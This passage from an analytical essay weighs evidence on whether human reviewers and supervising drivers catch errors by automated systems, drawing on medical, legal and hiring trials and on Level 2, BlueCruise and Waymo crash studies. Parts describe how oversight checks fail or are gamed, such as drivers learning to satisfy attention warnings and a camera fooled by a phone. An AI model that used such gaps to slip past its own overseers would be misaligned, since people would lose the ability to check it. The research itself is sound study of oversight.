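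Uber disputes the decision, says that its policies include human reviews, and has appealed. The EDPB says the company has stopped the violations. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, received the drivers' complaint in 2020, six years before the fine. Three earlier Dutch fines against Uber also remain unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). A driver who loses his income needs someone to look at his case long before a regulator can establish whether Uber's reviewers do their job.

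Regulators will soon have a better opportunity to examine the reviewers themselves. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that Europe's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027. The authorities could ask employers how often recruiters disagree with the software, which would reveal some of the most obvious rubber-stamping. But a disagreement rate has the same limits as an approval rate. The authorities would learn more by showing recruiters some qualified applicants whom the software had wrongly rejected and counting how many of those rejections the recruiters overturned.

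A regulator that asks for such evidence must also decide what happens when an organisation fails the test. Retraining is a sensible first response if the reviewers were rushed or badly prepared. If good reviewers with enough time still fail, the organisation should no longer be allowed to count them as a safeguard. Under the GDPR, it would then have to treat the decisions as automated, find a legal ground for them and offer people a way to contest them. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee does not meet Article 14, so its provider would have to redesign it or keep it off the market.

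## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems?

The first disagreement is about a question of fact, whether reviewers could pass such a test. Green and Brandwine think people are mostly bad at checking machines. Supporters of effective oversight think people can do it if the job gives them a fair chance. There is experimental evidence for both views. In some experiments, reviewers let most of the machine's errors through, and in others they removed more than four-fifths.

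### Doctors whose AI broke down

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, according to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026). Only six physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

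The last accuracy figure also shows how often physicians caught the AI's errors, though Neely takes the results as a warning about human review. The AI was always wrong in the final block, so physicians who got 58% of the sounds right must have overruled it at least that often. Without them, every answer would have been wrong. Some of the 58% may be luck, since a person who ignored the AI and guessed would sometimes be right. But at the start, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it only 81%, so their involvement made the results worse.

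Suppose an AI always either works or fails completely. Review lowers accuracy by nine points when the AI works and raises it by 58 when the AI fails, so it does more good than harm only if the AI fails in more than about 13% of cases. A hospital should be able to notice such frequent failures in other ways, for instance by comparing the AI's answers with later test results, so the physicians are most valuable before anyone notices the failure.

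The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues, which may have made the task harder for anyone. They call their results initial evidence. Neely still doubts that a claims assessor or junior lawyer who approves fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

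### Law students checking debt claims

Human reviewers seem to do better in debt cases in Los Angeles. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but staff must first check that the claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case, and the files average about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late.

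They then built an assistant that uses a language model to assess each requirement and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. In a controlled study, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those with the assistant judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and worked about 26% faster. They rejected 9 of 11 claims with a fatal defect, compared with 8 of 11 for the unaided students, and spotted 17 of 18 claims for too much money, compared with 11 of 18. They wrongly found fatal defects in 9% of sound claims, half the unaided rate.

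The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. They did much better than the people in Anthropic's test, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements studied, but by only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Averaged over all seven, the assistant was wrong about 7% of the time and its users about 6%. Since the users corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must have added new ones in at least 2% of their judgements, by overruling it when it was right or by running out of time. These new mistakes offset most of the gain from the corrections.

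### Errors that look like reasonable answers

People trained to evaluate AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians who got sound advice.

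If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the physicians got about 62% of those right. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors by never seeing them. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a simulation cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

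Even when a hiring system is biased, its individual decisions may contain no error for a reviewer to catch. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. The candidates had similar qualifications, but their names and club memberships signalled their race. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a simulated AI without a racial preference. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

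Each recommended candidate was good enough to interview, so a person looking at one shortlist would have had little reason to object. An auditor could find the bias only by looking across many shortlists. In this experiment, not using the AI would have worked better than reviewing its recommendations, though real recruiters may be less even-handed on their own than these participants were.

In a similar experiment at the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. They rejected nearly half of what they saw, far more than the Spanish police or the users of Claude Code, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they rejected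 fair and discriminatory advice equally often, so their disagreement did nothing to prevent discrimination. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals interviewed for the study often put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Paying closer attention to the AI's advice would not have changed those priorities.

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a machine's correct output. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed severe cases 20.6% of the time. Their error rate fell only slightly when they were assisted by an AI that had correctly flagged every severe case. Most of the errors were in a less obvious form of the disease, and these persisted despite the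 AI's prompts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics of human review who argue that if a machine is consistently more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer mostly adds noise.

### The record before 2025

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found worse results. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

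The broadest summary is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. These losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone in tasks where people created something, such as a text, and in tasks where people were already better than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

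The average does not show whether a particular reviewer is worth having, because it compares the human and AI together with the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, and nobody may know in advance which of the two is better. But the experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, which makes losses more likely if the meta-analysis's pattern holds. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), clinicians who used a customised GPT-4 to diagnose difficult cases scored up to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored slightly higher, though not significantly so. The Los Angeles assistant and its users may be a small exception to the pattern.

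Better AI can make human reviewers less accurate. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, more often accepted the AI's choice automatically, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. His model predicts this drop in accuracy over part of the range of AI quality, and the experiment shows that it can happen with experienced people doing their usual work. The experiment doesn't show how far accuracy would recover with an AI as good as the best current systems.

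Averages also hide differences between reviewers. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. As in other studies of prediction, the measure of accuracy may leave out some of a judge's reasons for an override. Still, letting every judge override would mostly produce bad overrides, while abolishing overrides would lose the good ones too. A court could give more discretion to judges with a good record, but it would have to track what happened after each override, and a judge might need years to build up enough cases.

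### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If anchoring is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the system's, a kind of measure psychologists call cognitive forcing. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, although people preferred less demanding designs.

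Newer trials in medicine are discouraging. In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians formed a view before they saw the AI's answer, and this did not improve their performance. In the final block, when the AI was always wrong, they did worse, scoring 52% compared with 65% for physicians who saw its answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so that gap could be partly chance.

Everett and colleagues also tested whether 70 clinicians did better when they saw the AI's opinion before or after working alone. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who worked alone first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better. The trial did not separate cases in which the AI was wrong, so it provides better evidence on overall accuracy than on whether clinicians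 catch the AI's errors.

It did reveal a problem with the procedure. Clinicians in the second group pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that their answers influenced its analysis anyway, so the second opinion they received may have repeated their own view. An office that wants two independent judgements has to collect both the person's answer and the machine's before sharing either with the other.

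Committing first also doesn't help people decide what to do when they disagree with the machine. A physician who was unsure of her answer may abandon it. The practice could still be worth doing as a measurement, because a record of what reviewers thought beforehand shows how often the machine changed their minds, and in which direction.

### Explanations and evidence

Another proposed fix is to have the system explain its answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: an answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step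 reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it about 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw the plain answer. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. The advantage over the plain answer remained in one analysis that accounted for this difference and disappeared in another.

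The harm from the lists is clearer. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors use lists of alternatives to prevent premature conclusions, but perhaps reading a finished list makes a reviewer feel that somebody has already compared the options.

Explaining how an algorithm works in general has not helped much either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

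Worledge and colleagues distinguish explanations of the machine's reasoning from evidence that lets a reviewer verify its answer. Their assistant might state that a debtor's last payment was in December 2022 and quote the sentence in the complaint that gives the date. The student can then check the page instead of judging whether an argument sounds plausible, which is a poor guide because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. The study did not compare the assistant with a version that lacked citations, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from them.

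Even a diligent reviewer may be unable to help without access to the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people guiding a coding agent could see only its visible output. The agent did not fully complete any task. Many faults inside a program can produce the same result on the screen, so the people could tell that something was wrong but not what to fix.

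### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues found it best to let an AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on a wider range of questions, including expert knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of human participants was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain over the model alone.

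The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule would have corrected fewer than a third of the AI's errors. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under a rule based on confidence, answers that are wrong but confident go unchecked, although they most need a second look.

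Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, but they improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions would defeat most experts. Specialists would probably have corrected more errors. Even so, the results suggest that an organisation should test whether its system's confidence predicts its errors before using that confidence to decide which cases people review. Reviewing random samples of the confident cases would help to catch errors that this rule misses.

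### Planted errors, workload and rotation

The case for planting errors rests largely on research into visual search. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A 2007 follow-up found that people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of frequent ones with feedback. Planting errors might work in the same way, by making errors more common and showing reviewers which ones they missed. But these experiments involved no AI, and searching a picture is much simpler than judging a benefit claim or a diagnosis.

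They also cast doubt on the catch rates from other laboratory studies. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, three of six were wrong, and by the end of the heart-sound trial the AI was never right. A reviewer whose system errs once in 200 cases will probably catch a smaller share of errors than those participants did, unless the errors are unusually obvious.

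A comparison from the Los Angeles court suggests that workload affects how many errors reviewers catch. Among 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with fatal defects, none of which the court had rejected. The unaided students, who had up to ten minutes per case instead of about four, rejected 8 of 11 defective requests. They also had a checklist and no backlog, so the extra time cannot explain the whole difference. These students also wrongly found fatal defects in 18% of sound claims. For a court that receives up to 30,000 requests a year, six more minutes on each would take about 3,000 hours.

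Rotation has the weakest support. Bainbridge's half-hour limit implies that people should change tasks often, but it concerns watching displays, not judging cases. A trial published in 2016 by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested a related idea on the mammograms of about 1.2 million women in England. Two readers checked each batch, and for some batches the second reader worked in the opposite order so that they would not both be tired at the same point. Reversing the order did not increase the number of cancers found. Skilled readers may not tire as laboratory volunteers do, or tiredness may matter less than other causes of error. An employer who introduces rotation should measure whether it helps before counting it as a safeguard.

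### Where reviewers catch most errors

The highest catch rates come from people who check a draft against facts they already have. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

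The figures below are not strictly comparable, because some count correct answers and others count any answer that differed from the machine's. The range is still striking:

| Reviewers | What they could check the output against | Share of the machine's errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing transcribed notes | What the doctor had said or done | About 88% |
| Physicians reviewing discharge notes | The patient's treatment | 5 of 6, for one error |
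| Radiologists shown one diagnosis | The scan | 69% to 75% |
| Physicians with a failed AI | The heart sound | About 58% |
| Law students shown quotations | The court file | More than half |
| Radiologists shown wrong mammogram ratings | The mammogram | 20% to 46% |
| Radiologists shown a list of diagnoses | The scan | 20% to 37% |

The figures for radiologists alone range from 20% to 75%, so professional skill does not explain the differences. Spitzer and colleagues' participants saw the same scans and had similar training, yet they followed a wrong diagnosis more than twice as often when it was at the top of a list. An employer who wants reviewers to catch more errors may gain more from changing what the screen shows than from recruiting better reviewers.

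How easily a reviewer can check an answer seems to matter most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI more as its answers became harder to verify. A doctor can catch a wrong drug name in a transcribed note because it contradicts something she knows, but a mammogram rating is a matter of judgement, and a radiologist who doubts it has only her own opinion to set against it. Review is therefore most useful where verifying an answer takes much less work than producing one, and where the reviewer has a source of information other than the machine.

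Even under good conditions, reviewers are likely to miss some errors. Omissions are hard to catch because a reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. The audit of discharge notes found six drafts that left something out. When physicians wrote notes on the same patients by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time. Those items were probably minor, but people who would not have included something themselves are unlikely to notice that a machine has left it out. Reviewers are also likely to miss systematic bias, as the hiring experiments show, and detecting it requires statistics rather than closer attention to each case.

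Most of these studies count the errors that get through in an experiment. Few measure false assurance, which is how an organisation behaves because it trusts its reviewers. The EDPS warns that deployers may assume operators will inevitably detect anything unusual, but it does not estimate how often deployers act on that assumption. *Usable Is Not Enough* observes that researchers who build literature-review tools with human checks rarely even ask whether users trust output they have not checked.

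The heart-sound trial comes closest, because it recorded both what the physicians reported and what they got wrong. A hospital that relied on its doctors to report AI failures would have heard from six of the 48, and might have taken the silence of the other 42 as a sign that the system was working.

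## Does a supervising driver make an automated car safer?

Cars provide evidence about human oversight on a much larger scale than any experiment. Police and insurers record crashes whether or not anyone is running a study, and Waymo's cars have driven far enough with nobody at the wheel for their crash rate to be measured. Krafcik's argument for removing the person also came from cars, so the evidence for it should be strongest here.

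The available studies don't compare the same automated system with and without a supervising driver. Studies of Level 2 systems compare partly automated cars with ordinary ones, which shows what buyers would lose by refusing the automation. Studies of Waymo compare human drivers with a system that engineers redesigned to drive without a supervisor.

### Crash rates of partly automated cars

Level 2 systems combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Manufacturers usually sell them together with crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, that act only when a collision is close. To find out whether partial automation prevents crashes, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the crash-avoidance features.

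The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), examined whether Level 2 systems made older Nissans and BMWs safer than crash-avoidance features alone. HLDI used insurance claims. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and that Nissan's Level 2 system brought no further reduction. BMW's system also added no significant benefit. But the claims did not show what kind of road a crash happened on, so minor collisions in car parks could have masked a benefit on highways.

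*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states on the same models. It counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on highways, which the systems had the best chance of preventing. Rogues with Nissan's system ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had nearly as large a reduction, 54%.

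She then looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system, and found the same advantage, so something else about those cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have good ones and the advantage was greatest in the dark. BMW's system made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes. Cicchino also cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

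David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concludes that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". But the cars in these studies were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. The researchers also knew only whether a car had the system, not whether the driver had switched it on. Most drivers use it occasionally, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

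Even a distracted supervising driver prevents many crashes, because Level 2 systems can't manage many routine situations. A car with such a system and nobody at the wheel would soon crash. However, the studies did not find that letting the car steer while the driver watches is safer than driving it oneself with emergency braking switched on.

Emergency features continue to do well in newer research. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that combinations of them cut claims by up to 39%. With these features, the person drives and the machine monitors for danger. That seems a better division of labour, since half an hour in which nothing happens doesn't make a sensor less likely to detect a hazard, as it can with a person.

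### How drivers learn to satisfy the reminders

In two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove partly automated cars for a month while cameras recorded them. The first, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), found that 29 people driving a Volvo were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a phone with the Level 2 system on than when they drove unaided. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month.

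Throughout the month, the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. Its cars had the latest software, with more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. But the researchers had also stressed the system's benefits when training this group, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits, so the study can't show whether the new warnings helped.

The second study followed 14 volunteers in a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it sensed nothing, it displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, or roughly one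 every three miles. In about half the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations to alarms fell by 64%. Video showed that the drivers were becoming less attentive. In the seconds around each reminder, they spent more of their time looking away from the road, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. They had learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel to avoid an alarm, and they went back to what they were doing sooner afterwards. Someone who saw only the escalations would have wrongly concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

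The study had only 14 drivers, so these percentages are rough, and one person caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. Still, it shows how a measure of oversight can improve while the oversight gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues expect something similar when employers monitor the people who review an AI agent's work.

A different approach is to give the driver more to do. Some systems stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, while others share the steering, allowing small adjustments without switching off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of highway driving. One video showed a pickup truck with a trailer weaving in and out of the next lane. When asked how they would pass it, owners of cars with shared steering chose to go hands-free 48% less often than other owners.

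People do not always do what they say in a survey, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways. Ford's BlueCruise, one of the systems in the survey that allow shared steering, was also driving in two of the best-documented fatal crashes.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways that Ford has approved, as long as they watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes, which should be a harder check to pass than a sensor in the wheel. Two crashes involving BlueCruise, eight days apart in 2024, killed three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both, and its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact.

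In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and he looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash.

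The camera system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. He could avoid a warning without meaning to by looking back and forth between the screen and the road.

The car could not be relied on to stop by itself either. At speeds above 65 mph, its cruise control did not slow for vehicles that it had never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The NTSB thinks the car's separate emergency braking system probably could not handle a stationary car at night and at that speed. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against this hazard. The owner's manual warned him to watch the road but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

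The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone in Philadelphia. A Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it, apparently to help. A Ford using BlueCruise hit the second car at 72 mph, where the limit was 45, and both of the other drivers died. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and cannabis may have made her impairment worse. She was also probably using a phone, which she appears to have held at the top of the steering wheel.

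For the last five seconds, the system recorded her as looking towards the windshield. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road, because the camera could see his eyes but not the phone between them and the windshield.

The San Antonio crash is better evidence about supervision than the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication and knew his car well, and the NTSB attributes his distraction to overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and going 27 mph over the limit, and might well have crashed in an ordinary car, although the NTSB also blames Ford for letting BlueCruise run that fast in a work zone.

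### Whether stricter monitoring would help

Europe's safety-testing programme, Euro NCAP, sets a higher standard for driver monitoring. To earn its top rating, a car should warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, and give another kind of warning when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so by this standard his car should have warned him about his short glances.

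It is less clear that he would have heeded it. BlueCruise did warn him, 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash, the second time when he was about 270 metres from the Honda. Each time he looked up and then went back to the screen. A warning can make a driver look at the road, but the driver needs more time to notice that a distant car isn't moving. A monitor that slowed the car or switched the automation off after repeated lapses might do more.

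Drivers also notice less when they expect nothing to happen. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief clips of driving and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. Wolfe and colleagues found the same effect when people searched cluttered pictures for rare targets. A driver who has supervised a car for 11,000 miles without meeting a stationary vehicle has little reason to expect one, no matter how often the car reminds him to look up.

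The NTSB wants the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require driver monitoring that detects phones in the driver's line of sight and accumulated short glances away from the road. It recommends that Ford make the same changes in its new cars and prevent drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is running. It also wants systems designed to keep drivers involved, because instructions and warnings have had limited effect. IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated Ford's system favourably against its competitors.

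Nobody knows how often such crashes occur, because manufacturers don't hear about all of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), after a series of crashes NHTSA has escalated an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires supervision despite its name.

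### Waymo's record without a driver

Professional supervisors can also fail, as the safety driver did in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

By then, Waymo was running a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from IIHS, is the most recent independent study of its safety. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver.

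Comparing these cars with human drivers is difficult, because companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people leave more than half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports on 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Only 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. For human drivers, they used police reports from the same urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet run without a driver.

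Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, and the margin of error runs from 60% to 75%. The difference varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
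| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to draw a conclusion from. The smaller advantage in San Francisco matters more, because Waymo did almost a third of its driving there and human drivers did only about an eighth of theirs. But weighting the human figures by where Waymo drove reduces its overall advantage only from 68% to 67%.

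Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles much less often than human drivers did. Elish had noted that many of the early accidents involving Google's cars were rear-end collisions. In this study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

The study has several weaknesses. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Waymo supplied its own mileage figures. Its cars covered only part of each urban area, and nearly half of their crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody knows how many miles either group drove on such roads. The human average also includes people who were drunk or distracted, so careful, sober drivers would be a stricter benchmark.

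Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but this is partly because its cars often had no occupants who could be injured. The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes.

The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period, but human drivers on those roads would have only about one in 50 million miles, and by chance they would have none about a third of the time. However, earlier studies that used other methods also found lower crash rates for Waymo, so the whole advantage is unlikely to come from how this study classified crashes.

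The Level 2 and Waymo results are hard to combine because the main studies of Level 2 systems looked at highways, which the Waymo study excluded. Together, they don't show that driverless cars are 68% safer than supervised ones.

### Crashes with and without a supervisor

Comparing Waymo's cars with and without a supervisor would be the most useful evidence for the argument about removal. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough to report to the police, 25 of them while a person was supervising. But according to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo publishes mileage only for driving with nobody in the driver's seat, so the 25 supervised crashes cannot be turned into a rate.

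The crash reports still contain a hint that supervision helps. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. The company's total was also 10, so there were none among the 25 supervised crashes. If a supervisor made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. We would expect this pattern if test drivers correct the car's own mistakes but can do little about other people running into it.

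This is weak evidence because it concerns the share of crashes that Waymo caused, not how often crashes happened. The supervised cars may have driven on different streets or in heavier traffic. If other drivers hit them more often there, Waymo's share would be lower even if the supervisor made no difference.

A test driver may be a more effective supervisor than a commuter in a Tesla. Test drivers are on duty and don't have to look for a charging station. Their job is to find the car's mistakes, and their employer can dismiss them if they are inattentive. But Uber's crash shows that these conditions don't guarantee attention.

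A proper test would run the same software on the same streets, with trained supervisors in some cars and nobody in the others, and compare the crash rates. The test would be hard to justify until the company was confident that the cars could drive alone, and by then the supervisors would have few mistakes to correct. A company could learn much the same by recording each time a supervisor intervened and simulating what the car would otherwise have done. The simulations would also show which interventions made things worse.

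Waymo still uses test drivers, managed by the contractor Transdev, and its driverless cars can get help from remote staff. In the IIHS study, "driverless" means only that no human driver was in the car. The database doesn't distinguish between remote staff who steer a vehicle and those who only advise it, so the study can't show how much of Waymo's record depends on remote help. The 68% therefore describes a redesigned system that includes some human help.

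Waymo's record shows that a mature system can run safely without a supervisor on board, but not that removing the supervisor made it safe.

### Why Mercedes and BMW gave up Level 3

If drivers are bad at supervising, one solution is to stop asking them to do it, as Level 3 systems do. Mercedes began selling one, Drive Pilot, in 2021, and BMW followed in 2024. Both companies withdrew Level 3 from their flagship cars in 2026.

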